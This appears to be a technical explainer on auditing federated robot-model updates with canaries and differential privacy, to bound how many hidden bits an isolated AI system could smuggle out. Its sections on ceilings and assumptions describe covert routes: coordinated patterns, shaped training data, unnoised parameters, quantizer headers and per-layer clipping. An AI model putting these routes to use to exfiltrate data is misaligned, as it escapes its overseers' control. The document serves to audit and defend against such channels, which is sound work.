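# Privacy auditing with canaries as a test of how much hidden data model updates can carry

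## The claim about hidden data in updates, and what a privacy audit measures

Privacy auditing measures experimentally how much a program's output reveals about its input. An auditor randomly decides whether to add a known item to the input, then guesses from the output whether it was added. If the guesses are right more often than the program's privacy guarantee allows, the guarantee is almost certainly false. Computer scientists developed the method to protect people whose records are used in statistics and machine learning models. It may also help test the claim that the files an isolated AI system sends out can carry only a limited number of hidden bits.

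In federated learning, for example, several sites train a shared model on their own data and send a central server only the changes in the model. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) did this with low-cost robot arms that learned to stack coloured cubes, at two sites in one experiment and three in another. Each site returned a count of its training samples and a model update, the vector of parameter changes exported after local training. The recorded demonstrations never left the site. A full update for the model that controlled the arms is 7.24 GB, or about 58 billion bits. Training only adapters, which are small add-on matrices, cuts this to 0.24 GB, still nearly 2 billion bits.

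Suppose the operator of such a fleet exports only model updates, processes each one before export, and claims that each can carry at most ten hidden bits. This claim is about covert capacity, the largest number of hidden bits that an update can reliably carry on average, whatever code the sender uses. Costa, Pinelli and colleagues (2021) showed in *Covert Channel Attack to Federated Learning Systems* that federated updates can carry hidden messages.

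### One update on its way out

The operator relies on three operations to get from 58 billion bits down to ten. A toy update with two coordinates, (3, 4), is enough to illustrate them.

This vector has length 5. Clipping scales it down to a maximum length, the clipping norm C. With C = 1, the update becomes (0.6, 0.8). This limits the strength of any signal a sender writes into the update, because the clipped update is never longer than C.

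Next comes noise. Rangwala, Sinnott and Buyya (2025), in *Topology-Aware Differential Privacy in Hierarchical Federated Learning*, write the two operations together as

exported update = clip(update, C) + noise, with noise drawn from N(0, σ²C²) in each coordinate.

Here σ is the noise multiplier, the standard deviation of the noise divided by the clipping norm C. With σ = 1, the random draws might be −0.5 and +0.9, and the update becomes (0.1, 1.7). The noise limits how precisely a receiver can read the signal that remains after clipping. Doubling C doubles both the permitted signal and the noise, so σ is the number to check, and a large clipping norm is not a warning sign by itself.

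Quantization then rounds each coordinate to one of a few permitted values. With steps of 0.5, the toy update becomes (0, 1.5). Rounding limits how many different files the system can produce, so an update can carry at most the number of bits per coordinate times the number of coordinates. The adapter update of Duan and colleagues has 0.12 billion parameters, which allows 120 million bits even at one bit each, so a limit of ten bits can only come from clipping and noise.

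Ordinary rounding after noise is added cannot weaken a privacy guarantee, because no computation on an output can reveal more about the input than the output already did. But some designs combine rounding and noise in one step. *Privacy-Preserving Quantized Federated Learning with Diverse Precision* (2025) describes a randomized quantizer that itself provides the privacy, so the auditor must treat that quantizer as the source of noise.

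Where the noise is added also matters. In the standard federated algorithm, as *DP-LAC* (2026) describes it, noise is added to the sum of all the clients' clipped updates, so someone who can read a single device's update before the summing sees no noise. Rangwala and colleagues have each participant add noise before sending. Limiting how much hidden data every exported update can carry requires adding noise at this earlier point, and running the clipping and noise in code that the sender cannot modify.

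### Differential privacy and the terms of an audit

Differential privacy is the standard way to state what clipping and noise achieve. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, treat a private algorithm as a channel between data and output, which is also the natural picture for hidden messages. A randomized program M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two inputs x and x′ that differ in one unit, and for every set S of possible outputs,

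Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, if some kind of output appears 10% of the time without a certain record, it can appear at most 27% of the time with it. The added δ allows for rare failures and must be very small. Sarwate and colleagues point out that a program that publishes one record, picked at random from n, satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n.

The privacy unit is whatever counts as one change of input: a training example, a device's data or a whole update. In the two-site robot experiment, each site held 150 demonstrations. If the unit is one demonstration, the guarantee limits what an update reveals about any single demonstration but is much weaker for all 150 together. Rangwala and colleagues clip the site's entire update, so their unit is the whole participant, however many training steps the site ran before exporting.

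A claim also needs a definition of the change it covers. Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2025), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, distinguish adding or removing a record from replacing one record with another. For whole updates, removing one clipped to norm C moves the result by at most C, while replacing it with its exact opposite can move the result by 2C. Gaussian differential privacy measures how easily the two results can be told apart using mu, the distance between the means of two unit-variance normal distributions that are equally hard to tell apart. For a single noised update, mu is at most 1/σ for removal and 2/σ for replacement, and the 2/σ limit applies when a sender can choose between a pattern and its opposite.

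A canary is a known example, gradient or update that the auditor includes or leaves out at random. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) used a deliberately mislabelled picture of a handwritten digit as its canary. A distinguisher is a rule that guesses from the output whether the canary was included; much of the literature calls it a membership-inference attack. The paper's distinguisher guessed "included" if the finished model's loss on the picture (a measure of how badly the model predicts its label) was below 2.64.

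They trained 100,000 models with the canary picture and 100,000 without it. The distinguisher wrongly answered "included" in 174 of the runs without the canary, a false positive rate of 0.174%. It missed the canary in about 95% of the runs that included it, which is the false negative rate. It still made 28 correct detections for every false one. The program's developers had claimed, based on a proof, that epsilon was at most 0.21, which permits a ratio of only about 1.23.

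This was a black-box audit, in which the auditor sees only the final model or its answers, whereas a white-box auditor sees every intermediate update. Annamalai and colleagues note that federated learning discloses intermediate updates by design. Whoever receives the robot fleet's exports therefore has white-box access, and an auditor who examines only the final model assumes an observer with less access than the real one.

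Mutual information is the average number of bits that an output reveals about an input. If a sender hides the result of a fair coin flip in an update and the receiver can always recover it, the mutual information is 1 bit. If the output is unrelated to the coin, it is 0. If the receiver's guess is right three times in four, with errors equally likely in both directions, the guess carries about 0.19 bits. Three in four is also the best success rate anyone can achieve against a program with ε = 1.1 and δ = 0, because Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, put the maximum at e^ε/(e^ε + 1). Limiting the covert capacity of a whole update requires a capacity formula, because the limit must hold for every code the sender could use. Published bounds are often narrower. The one that Rangwala and colleagues derive covers a single secret, the mix of classes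 in a site's local data, and a sender may prefer to transmit something else.

### Proofs bound epsilon from above, audits from below

A proof of differential privacy covers every pair of neighbouring inputs and every possible output, so the claimed epsilon is an upper bound on the true one. An audit tries one pair of inputs, or a few, with the distinguishers the auditor thought of. It can show that the program leaks at least a certain amount, which makes the empirical epsilon a lower bound.

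Even if the proof is sound, an audit is useful because the code may not match it. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, examined 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations that affected their guarantees. One common error is miscalculating the sensitivity, the most that one unit can change a result, which determines how much noise the program must add. Tramèr and colleagues traced their case to this error. The code divided the sensitivity by the batch size, although clipping had already taken the batch size into account. The batch size was 4,096, so the noise was too small by a factor of 4,096.

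An audit refutes a differential privacy claim if it measures more privacy loss than the claim allows. Differential privacy has to hold for all neighbouring inputs, so one statistically solid counterexample is enough, however odd the canary.

An audit that estimates an epsilon below the claimed value is inconclusive, because it may have missed a violation. In *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), the researchers claimed an epsilon of 1.27 and then deliberately reduced the noise. Their own method detected the violation once the true bound had reached 1.57, while older methods still found nothing wrong at 2.17. In *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms*, D'Silva, Nepal and Kanhere (2026) audited a program that publishes synthetic networks with a claimed epsilon of 0.1. Counting the edges in the published network exposed a violation,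 but on the same pair of inputs, a test based on the network's highest PageRank score (a measure of how central a node is) did not.

Researchers differ on what it means when an audit fails to refute a privacy guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues write that clients "can be assured" at some confidence level that the implementation satisfies the guarantee. D'Silva and colleagues write that an unsuccessful audit is never a certificate of privacy. Their view is better supported, because the confidence level, as Steinke and colleagues define it, limits the chance that the audit overstates epsilon. That level is typically 95%, and it does not limit how far the true epsilon lies above the audited one.

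More computing power will not make the stronger reading hold either. In *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, Gilbert and McMillan (2018) proved that verifying a guarantee only by querying a program takes an infeasible number of queries at commonly used settings, even when the verifier has an untrusted description of the program. They conclude that either the verifier must accept a weak guarantee or the owner must provide side information or access. Someone auditing a sealed robot fleet therefore has a reason to negotiate access before starting.

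### From protected records to a deliberate sender

A tool for protecting hospital patients can also be used against a machine that smuggles data out, because the definition doesn't depend on where the input came from or who picked it. The inequality holds for every pair of neighbouring inputs, including a pair that a sender chose because an accomplice can easily tell them apart.

Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, model an audit as communication over a noisy channel. The random choice of whether to include a canary is the bit, the program under test is the channel, and the distinguisher's guess is the attempt to read the bit. Low error rates mean that the channel is less noisy than the privacy guarantee requires. The same model applies to a sender who includes a certain pattern to signal 1 and leaves it out to signal 0, and if an auditor can read such bits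 reliably, the sender's accomplice can too.

There are two differences to watch.

An auditor normally uses the simplest code, a canary that is either present or absent. A sender is free to choose a more complex code, and can pick from a large set of patterns agreed in advance, spread each pattern over millions of coordinates, and add redundancy so that the message survives the noise. The number of bits an auditor reads therefore shows only what one code can carry, and a better code may carry more.

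The sender may also control more than one record. Suppose the operator of the two-site fleet proves ε = 0.1 per demonstration, with δ = 0. If a sender can shape all 150 demonstrations at a site, a rule called group privacy gives a limit of 150 × 0.1 = 15. Since e^15 is more than three million, this is practically no limit. A system that can write its update directly doesn't need to shape demonstrations at all, so the sensible privacy unit against a deliberate sender is the whole update. Even then, the losses add up over time. By the simplest accounting rule, k updates with a guarantee of ε each have a joint guarantee of only kε.

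### The steps of an audit

1. Fix the claim. Write down ε, δ, the privacy unit, whether a change means removal or replacement, how many updates the claim covers, and at what point the receiver reads them. D'Silva and colleagues treat the neighbouring relation as part of the claim, to settle before the audit starts. The operator here is in much the same position as a software vendor with a privacy product, and NIST, the US standards agency, has published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* to help organizations assess what vendors promise.

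2. Choose the canaries. They must differ by exactly one privacy unit, or the result will not bear on the claim. If the unit is a whole update, a planted update comes closer to what a deliberate sender could do than a planted training example does.

3. Choose the distinguisher. This includes any threshold, which the auditor should set on trial runs and then throw those runs away. Tramèr and colleagues trained 2,000 models just to find the value 2.64 and used none of them in the final count. Tuning and testing on the same runs would make the stated confidence worthless.

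4. Run the system. Let a random draw decide whether each canary goes in, apply the clipping, noise and quantization that the deployed system uses, and record every guess next to the truth.

5. Compute the bound. Take the upper confidence limits of the two error rates, α for false positives and β for false negatives. Xiang and colleagues give the lower bound on epsilon as the largest of ln((1 − δ − α)/β), ln((1 − δ − β)/α) and 0. For the digit picture the limits were α = 0.00274 and β = 0.95509, with δ = 0.00001. The first expression gives only 0.04, but the second gives 2.79, more than ten times the claimed 0.21.

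6. Interpret the result. If the bound exceeds the claimed epsilon, the claim is false at the stated confidence, and any ceiling in bits that the operator derived from it loses its support. The ceiling might still be true, but the operator now needs another argument for it. If the bound is lower, the auditor can report which canaries and distinguishers found no violation, and should leave the word "confirmed" out of the report.

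## Converting between epsilon and bits per update

For example, a robot might export one update a day, with 1 million parameters at 8 bits each, or 8 million raw bits. Before export, the operator's software clips the whole update to length C, adds Gaussian noise with σ = 1, and rounds every coordinate to 8 bits. The number of hidden bits the file can carry depends almost entirely on σ, and at σ = 1 it is less than one.

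### The ceiling that clipping and noise set

The calculation is the standard one for a signal of limited power in Gaussian noise. Write X for the clipped update, Z for the noise, Y = X + Z for the result, and d for the number of parameters. The mutual information between X and Y is the uncertainty (entropy) of Y, minus the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

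1. For someone who knows X, only the noise is uncertain. So H(Y | X) equals the entropy of the noise, (d/2) log₂(2πe σ²C²).

2. Clipping keeps the squared length of X at or below C². The noise adds dσ²C² on average, so the average squared length of Y is at most C² + dσ²C².

3. Among all distributions with a given average squared length, a Gaussian spread evenly over the coordinates has the most entropy. So H(Y) is at most (d/2) log₂(2πe(σ²C² + C²/d)).

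4. Subtracting gives the ceiling:

I(X; Y) ≤ (d/2) log₂(1 + 1/(dσ²)).

The clipping norm cancels out. Because ln(1 + x) is never more than x, the ceiling is at most 1/(2σ² ln 2), or about 0.72/σ² bits.

At σ = 1, an update with one parameter could carry 0.50 bits, one with ten parameters 0.69 bits, and one with a million 0.72 bits. Adding more parameters barely raises this further, because the sender has to divide a fixed length C among them. An even split across a million parameters leaves a signal of C/1000 in each, against noise of size C.

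At σ = 1 the ceiling is therefore 0.72 bits a day, or about 263 bits a year, enough for two 128-bit encryption keys. If σ is really 0.5, the ceiling is four times as high, at 2.9 bits a day or 1,053 a year. The operator who claimed ten bits per update needs σ to be at least 0.27. These figures are for one robot. A fleet of 1,000 at σ = 1 could leak up to 263,000 bits a year.

A sender with a large set of agreed patterns can come close to the ceiling, but only by spreading each message over many days, because a single update at σ = 1 can't reliably carry even one bit.

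The ceiling on bits per update applies to everything in the update, including what the robot has legitimately learned. At σ = 1 the noise vector is about 1,000 times as long as the update, so a useful model requires combining very many updates. If a single robot's update noticeably improves the model, the auditor has reason to suspect that the noise is weaker than stated.

### What the ceiling assumes

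The claim must specify who generates the noise, because the noise must be independent of the sender and unknown to the accomplice. An accomplice who knows the noise can subtract it. Only rounding then limits the message, and the file can again carry something like 8 million bits.

The noise must also be fresh every day. If the generator repeats a noise vector, the accomplice can subtract one day's file from the other's to cancel the noise. Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, give the extreme case, in which one output is a secret encrypted with a random key and another is the key. Each reveals nothing by itself, but together they reveal the secret. With fresh, independent noise, the daily ceilings add up, so 0.72 bits a day becomes 263 bits a year.

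The ceiling of 0.72 bits holds only if the software clips the whole update at once. If it instead clips each of 50 layers separately to length C and adds the same noise, the full update can be √50 times as long as C, and the ceiling rises to 36 bits. Parameters that bypass the noise are worse, because a hundred of them at 8 bits each can carry 800 bits a day.

Quantizing after the noise is added can't raise the figure, as long as the rounding step uses only Y. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, prove that a privacy guarantee likewise survives any later processing, even if that processing is randomized. Many quantizers, however, first choose a scale that fits the range of the data. If the software computes that scale from the update before adding noise, and writes it into the file header as a 32-bit number, the header can carry up to 32 bits a day, which is 44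 times the ceiling for the update itself.

### Mu, sigma and rho

A receiver looking for one known pattern can reduce the million coordinates to a single score by taking the dot product of the output and the pattern, then dividing by the pattern's length and by σC. Without the pattern, the score follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Adding a pattern of length C moves the mean to 1/σ, and adding its opposite moves it to −1/σ. Mu is the distance between the two means being compared, so it is 1/σ when the update is either included or excluded and 2/σ when it is added with one sign or the other.

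*Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Chen, Pandey and Awan, 2026) gives the general rule that mu is the largest distance one privacy unit can move the result, divided by the standard deviation of the noise.

Over repeated releases, the total mu is the square root of the sum of the squared mu values for each release. For 365 updates with mu = 1 each, the total is √365, or about 19.1.

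Operators may instead report rho, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy, which limits certain averages of the privacy loss. The privacy loss is the logarithm of the ratio of an output's probability under one input to its probability under another. For Gaussian noise, rho = mu²/2. The total rho for several releases is the sum of their individual values.

Bun and Steinke prove that a program with a single input entry reveals at most rho nats about it, so rho converts directly to bits (a nat is 1.44 bits). Their definition compares any two values of the entry, so here mu is 2/σ. At σ = 1, rho is 2 and the limit is 2.9 bits. This limit is valid but four times higher than necessary, because it is based on the distance between the two updates that lie furthest apart. Comparing every possible update with the all-zero update in the middle is enough, and it gives a mu of 1, a rho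 of 0.5 and a limit of 0.72 bits, the same as the Gaussian calculation. For the year, the limit is 19.1²/2, or 182.5 nats, which is again 263 bits.

If an operator reports rho without saying that the noise is Gaussian, for example because a randomized quantizer provides some of it, the auditor can't assume that mu is √(2 rho). Chen and colleagues worked out the largest mu that a given rho allows. For rho = 0.5 it is 1.28, compared with 1 for Gaussian noise. An audit that measured a mu of 1.2 would therefore refute a claim of Gaussian noise at σ = 1, but not a claim that only gives rho as 0.5.

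### Why the unit has to be the whole update

Suppose the operator calibrated the noise to protect single training examples. The robot adds up contributions from 150 examples, each clipped to length c, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10c. For one example, mu is 0.1, and the operator can truthfully claim an epsilon of about 0.34 at δ = 0.00001. The update can reveal at most 0.007 bits about any one example, given the others.

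A sender who shapes all 150 examples can make their contributions point the same way. The update is then up to 150c long, mu is 15, and the ceiling is 162 bits a day, which is 150² (22,500) times the ceiling for one example. Bun and Steinke prove that rho for a group of k entries grows at most as k², and that Gaussian noise reaches this limit.

If the 150 examples vary independently, the theorem limits the total to n × rho instead of n² × rho. When what varies is whether each example is present, that total is at most 150 × 0.005 nats, or 1.1 bits. Ordinary training data may be fairly close to independent, but someone hiding a message would coordinate the examples.

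Even the 162-bit figure holds only if the training code computes and clips each contribution correctly. If the system can write its update directly, only clipping the finished update immediately before adding noise limits how many bits it can carry. The corresponding epsilon is calculated with the whole update as the privacy unit.

### From a pure epsilon to bits

In *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010) treated a private program as a communication channel. They defined the worst-case leak as the channel's capacity, which is the largest mutual information over all ways of choosing the input, and proved that a pure epsilon (one with δ = 0) limits the mutual information.

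Cuff and Yu give a sharp form of the main step. If no output is more than e^ε times likelier under one input than under another, the average privacy loss between the two is at most

ε (e^ε − 1)(1 − e^−ε) / ((e^ε − 1) + (1 − e^−ε)) nats,

which simplifies to ε tanh(ε/2). The mutual information can't exceed the largest such average over all pairs of inputs. For pure privacy of a whole update, then,

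bits per update ≤ 1.44 × ε × tanh(ε/2).

This gives a limit of 0.007 bits at ε = 0.1, 0.67 at ε = 1 and 11.5 at ε = 8. To guarantee at most ten bits this way, the operator needs an ε of 6.9 or less. For small values, the limit is roughly proportional to ε², so halving ε cuts the limit to about a quarter.

The bound on average privacy loss cannot be lowered, because randomized response reaches it exactly. Randomized response reports a single bit truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise flips it. The limit on bits is looser, and at ε = 1 randomized response transmits only 0.16 bits.

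There is no conversion in the other direction. A program could hold one of 1,000 values and publish a different one, picked at random from the remaining 999. Its output rules out only one value, so it reveals 0.0014 bits. Its epsilon is infinite because it never publishes the true value but can publish any other. Alvim and colleagues use a channel of this kind to show that capacity can approach zero while epsilon grows without limit. An audit that finds a large epsilon therefore refutes a privacy claim, but it doesn't show that many bits can get out.

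### What delta lets through

Gaussian noise never satisfies a pure epsilon, because in the far tails one input can be any number of times likelier than the other. So an epsilon for the running example always comes with a delta. Steinke and colleagues quote the exact relation, which in terms of mu is

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For mu = 1 and δ = 0.00001 they obtain ε = 4.38. Operators who use a simpler conversion will report a different number for the same noise. Bun and Steinke's formula, rho + 2√(rho × ln(1/δ)), gives 5.30.

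A δ of 0.00001 may be negligible for a hospital record, but the number of bits it can let through grows with the size of the input. A program that sends the complete file with probability 0.00001 and a blank the rest of the time satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001. This program is an erasure channel, and Cuff and Yu give its capacity as δ times the number of bits in the input. For the running example, that is 0.00001 × 8 million, or 80 bits per update on average.

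This average comes from rare leaks of the complete 8-million-bit file. One robot would send it about once in 274 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would do so about once in 100 days.

A usable limit for a whole update has to count both parts. Compare each possible update with the all-zero update, and split the outputs into a part that respects the factor e^ε and a remainder with probability at most δ. The first part reveals at most about 1.44 × ε bits. In the remainder, assume that the receiver gets the entire file. So

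bits per update ≤ 1.44 × ε + δ × (raw bits in the file),

plus a term that is below 0.001 here. For ε = 4.38 and δ = 0.00001 the result is 6.3 + 80, or 86 bits. The true ceiling for the same noise is 0.72.

Much of the excess comes from the choice of delta. The same noise also satisfies ε = 6.2 at δ = 10⁻⁹, which gives 8.9 bits. An auditor who receives only an epsilon and a delta should first multiply delta by the file size. If the product is more than a small fraction of a bit, the operator should restate the claim at a smaller delta. Asking for σ is better still, because the clipping norm and the noise determine the ceiling directly.

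### De's separation, and the bound for canary bits

The gap between pure and approximate privacy becomes much larger when one input contains many privacy units. In *Lower bounds in differential privacy*, De (2011) considered a database with n entries. A pure guarantee of ε per entry limits the mutual information between the database and the output to 3εn. De measures privacy in powers of 2, so this ε differs slightly from the usual one. De proved that approximate privacy has no useful limit of this kind. For any ε between 0 and 1, even with a δ that shrinks exponentially in n, some (ε, δ)-private program reveals nearly n bits about the database.

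De's construction is a code, much like one a covert sender would design. It consists of about 2ⁿ⁽¹⁻η⁾ lists of n zeros and ones, where η is small, and any two lists differ in a fixed fraction of their positions. The database is one of these lists, picked at random. The program answers 80n questions about it and adds Gaussian noise to the answers, large enough to hide a change in any one entry. But any two lists in the code differ in many entries, so their answers are far enough apart that the receiver can almost always identify the database by picking the list whose answers are nearest to the output.

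Steinke and colleagues nevertheless prove a limit under (ε, δ)-privacy. They assume m canaries, each included or left out by its own fair coin flip, and show that the output reveals at most

m × [δ + (1 − δ)(1 − h(q))] bits, with q = 1/(e^ε + 1)

about the m flips. Here h(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the binary entropy, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability q. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, 1,000 canaries reveal at most 160 bits. The earlier result that they improved on would have allowed about 2,480 bits, which is no limit at all for 1,000 coin flips.

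The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about the input. When the input is independent coin flips, no entry gives information about another, so the receiver has to recover each bit from its own noisy entry. De's lists are heavily correlated, so the receiver gains from reading the entries together. Steinke and colleagues note that no such limit can exist with a nonzero delta if the inputs are unrestricted.

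An auditor designs the canaries and can make them independent, but a sender has no reason to do so. The formula therefore limits what an audit with m canaries can read out, but it does not give the sender's capacity. For one on/off choice a day at ε = 1, the formula gives at most 58 bits a year. It does not cover a sender who uses more than two patterns a day or a code that runs over several days.

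De's program used Gaussian noise and is consistent with the ceiling of 0.72/σ². Its noise hides only single entries, so σ is small when measured against the full distance between two lists, and the ceiling is high. The ceiling can't be recovered from a per-entry epsilon and delta.

### When privacy and mutual information are equivalent

Cuff and Yu prove that, under certain conditions, differential privacy is equivalent to a limit on mutual information. Those conditions matter for an auditor using the theorem to convert epsilon into bits per model update.

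Their definition limits what the output reveals about one entry to someone who already knows all the others, under the worst possible distribution of the data. This limit is weaker than pure privacy and at least as strong as (ε, δ)-privacy. It is equivalent to (ε, δ)-privacy if either the entries or the outputs can take only finitely many values.

Cuff and Yu's quantity is limited by its assumption that an observer already knows all the other entries. In one of their examples, every entry in a database holds the same bit, and the program publishes the average with a little noise. Someone who knows none of the entries learns the bit from the output, but an observer who knows all but one learns nothing, because the last entry must match the others. This problem disappears when the whole update is the only entry, because there are no others to know, and the quantity is then the channel capacity.

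The remaining condition holds too, since an 8-bit file can take only finitely many values. But the loss in the conversion grows with the logarithm of the number of possible values, which is 8 million bits here. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the general formula allows about 7.4 million bits per update, while splitting the outputs as above gives 81 bits. The equivalence shows that the two bounds go to zero together, but the general formula has no practical use for a file of this size.

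### From error rates to a floor

An audit produces error rates, and these convert into a floor, a number of bits that the updates demonstrably can carry. Xiang and colleagues use the fact that a canary test with equal error rates is a binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit with a fixed probability. If a fair coin decides whether the canary goes in, and the guess is wrong with probability e in both directions, the guess carries

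1 − h(e) bits.

The covert capacity must be at least this large because the guess is computed from the output. To give the bound a confidence level, the auditor uses the upper confidence limit of the error rate.

At σ = 1, the best possible test of whether an update was included has mu = 1 and errs with probability Φ(−1/2), or 30.9%, which gives a lower bound of 0.11 bits. If the choice is instead between sending a pattern and sending its opposite, mu is 2, the error rate falls to 15.9%, and the lower bound rises to 0.37 bits.

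| | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling per update | 0.72 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Ceiling per year | 263 bits | 1,053 bits |
| Epsilon at δ = 0.00001, update included or excluded | 4.38 | 10.0 |
| On/off test: mu | 1 | 2 |
| On/off test: lowest equal error rate | 30.9% | 15.9% |
| On/off test: floor | 0.11 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Opposite-sign test: mu | 2 | 4 |
| Opposite-sign test: lowest equal error rate | 15.9% | 2.3% |
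| Opposite-sign test: floor | 0.37 bits | 0.84 bits |

Even a perfect opposite-sign test therefore demonstrates only about half of what the update can carry at σ = 1. Part of the gap exists because a yes-or-no guess discards how clear the score was. A receiver who keeps the score gets about 0.49 bits from the same two patterns. Reaching 0.72 bits requires a larger set of patterns.

The floor is also an insensitive way to catch an operator whose noise is too weak. It can refute a ceiling of 0.72 bits only if the error rate is below 4.8%. Testing σ is more sensitive. Suppose the upper confidence limit for the error rate of an opposite-sign test is 10%. The floor is then 0.53 bits, which is compatible with the claimed ceiling. But at σ = 1, no test of this kind can have an error rate below 15.9%, so this result refutes the claimed noise level.

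The same measurement gives a new estimate of the ceiling. An equal error rate of 10% corresponds to a mu of at least 2.56. With opposite signs, mu is 2/σ, so σ is at most 0.78 and the ceiling is at least 1.2 bits instead of 0.72. This estimate assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that clipping works as stated, whereas the floor of 0.53 bits needs neither assumption.

Many tests have very unequal error rates. With a false positive rate α, a false negative rate β and a fair coin, the guess carries

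h((1 − β + α)/2) − (h(α) + h(β))/2 bits.

For the mislabelled digit picture, the error limits that put epsilon at 2.79 or more give only 0.017 bits per training run, because the distinguisher very rarely output "included". Epsilon depends on the most revealing outputs, however rare they are, while mutual information averages over all outputs. A strict threshold like this one is therefore better for refuting a claimed epsilon, and a threshold that makes the two error rates roughly equal is better for getting the highest lower bound in bits.

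## Choosing and inserting the canaries

Every error rate in an audit depends on the canary. If the canary is weak, the distinguisher does little better than guessing, even when the noise is far too small. The auditor therefore has to decide early which canary to insert and where.

### Where the canary goes in

The auditor can plant a training example, a gradient or a whole update. A planted example, such as a fake demonstration for a robot arm, goes through the same processing as real data. A gradient is the vector of parameter changes computed from the training data at one step. A planted gradient bypasses the data and the model and enters just before clipping. A planted update enters after local training, just before the software clips the export and adds noise.

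The auditor should choose a canary that matches the privacy unit in the operator's claim. To test a claim about single training examples, the auditor can plant one example, or one gradient that the code clips like any example's. To test a claim about everything one person or device contributes, the auditor has to plant a whole contributor. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) does this with a canary user who is either present in the pool of users or missing from it. The auditor can directly test a limit in bits per update only by planting an update.

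A mismatch can make an audit reject a correct claim or miss a false one. For the operator whose noise protects single examples with a mu of 0.1, a planted update as long as all 150 examples together would show a mu of 15 and seem to refute a correct claim. Suppose instead that the operator claims σ = 1 for the whole update, and the auditor plants a single demonstration among 150. If all the contributions have equal length and unrelated directions, clipping leaves the canary with a length of about C/12. Even if σ is really 0.1, the canary's mu is only 0.8, which is below the claimed limit of 1, so the audit doesn't detect the false claim.

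The result of an audit also depends heavily on the auditor's access. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* audited image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The models were trained with a claimed epsilon of 8 using DP-SGD, the standard private training method, which clips each example's gradient and adds noise at every step. When the auditor planted gradients and saw every update, the empirical epsilon averaged 7.09. When the auditor planted one image and saw only the final model, it was about 1.6, even with 1,000 models trained with the image and 1,000 without it.

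Planting images and observing every update gave a bound close to the claimed epsilon for one type of network and well below it for another. Using only the first 250 training steps gave a higher bound than using all 2,500, so an auditor who plants examples should concentrate on early updates.

A planted gradient or update should enter before the clipping step and be longer than the clipping threshold C, perhaps ten times as long. Otherwise the audit tests only the noise and not the clipping. When researchers deliberately made their code clip the average gradient of a batch instead of each gradient, an audit with planted gradients gave an empirical epsilon above 35, while the claimed epsilon was 1.27.

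### Random secrets and the exposure score

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, planted sentences such as "The random number is 281265017" in a language model's training text. The nine digits were random. After training, they computed how likely the model considered each of the billion possible numbers and sorted the list. The position of the true number is its rank, and its exposure is

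exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

The planted number ranked first, so its exposure was log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or 29.9 bits. Its probability under the model was about 15 times that of the second-ranked number, which differed in one digit. At rank 1,000, the exposure would have been 19.9 bits.

If the model has learned nothing about the secret, every rank is equally likely. The exposure then has a median of 1 bit and a mean of 1.44 bits, so small positive values are not evidence that the model has learned the secret. An exposure of at least x bits occurs by chance with probability 2⁻ˣ, about one in a thousand for 10 bits.

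This also means exposure can be used to test a claimed epsilon. If the secret was inserted once, the probability of an exposure of x or more under differential privacy is at most e^ε × 2⁻ˣ + δ. Under a claim of ε = 1, an exposure of 10 or more has a probability of at most 0.27%, so a single canary with that score refutes the claim at better than 99% confidence. Refuting ε = 8 at 95% confidence requires an exposure of about 16.

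The calculation fails if the auditor inserts the secret several times, because each copy is a separate privacy unit. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's sentence completion tool for email, by inserting canaries between 1 and 10,000 times. Exposure was negligible for rare canaries and reached only 10 after 10,000 insertions. That result shows how the model memorizes repeated text, but it can't refute a guarantee for single examples.

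Exposure is measured in bits, but it is not the same as covert capacity. A sender whose secret ranks first among a billion candidates every time has sent about 30 bits, but one high score doesn't show that the secret would reliably rank first. With a billion candidates, an exposure of 10 still leaves the receiver with about a million to choose from.

The score also depends on the list of candidates. An auditor who compares the secret with only 1,000 alternatives can directly measure at most about 10 bits. Carlini and colleagues extended the range by fitting a curve to the candidates' scores, which adds an assumption about the tail of their distribution.

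Researchers still use the method. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) plants random codes in fine-tuning data and ranks them by likelihood. This can reveal slight memorization even when the model never produces the codes. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) applies exposure to models that predict people's movements, so the secret doesn't have to be text. For a robot, it could be a random sequence of gripper positions in a demonstration.

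### Ordinary, mislabelled and synthetic examples

The easiest canary to use is an ordinary example that the auditor includes or leaves out at random. It usually works poorly, because a model that has learned the task handles the example well whether or not it trained on it. A mislabelled example works better, since the model can predict the wrong label only by memorizing it. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* found that mislabelled and blank images gave the strongest results when the auditor saw only the final model.

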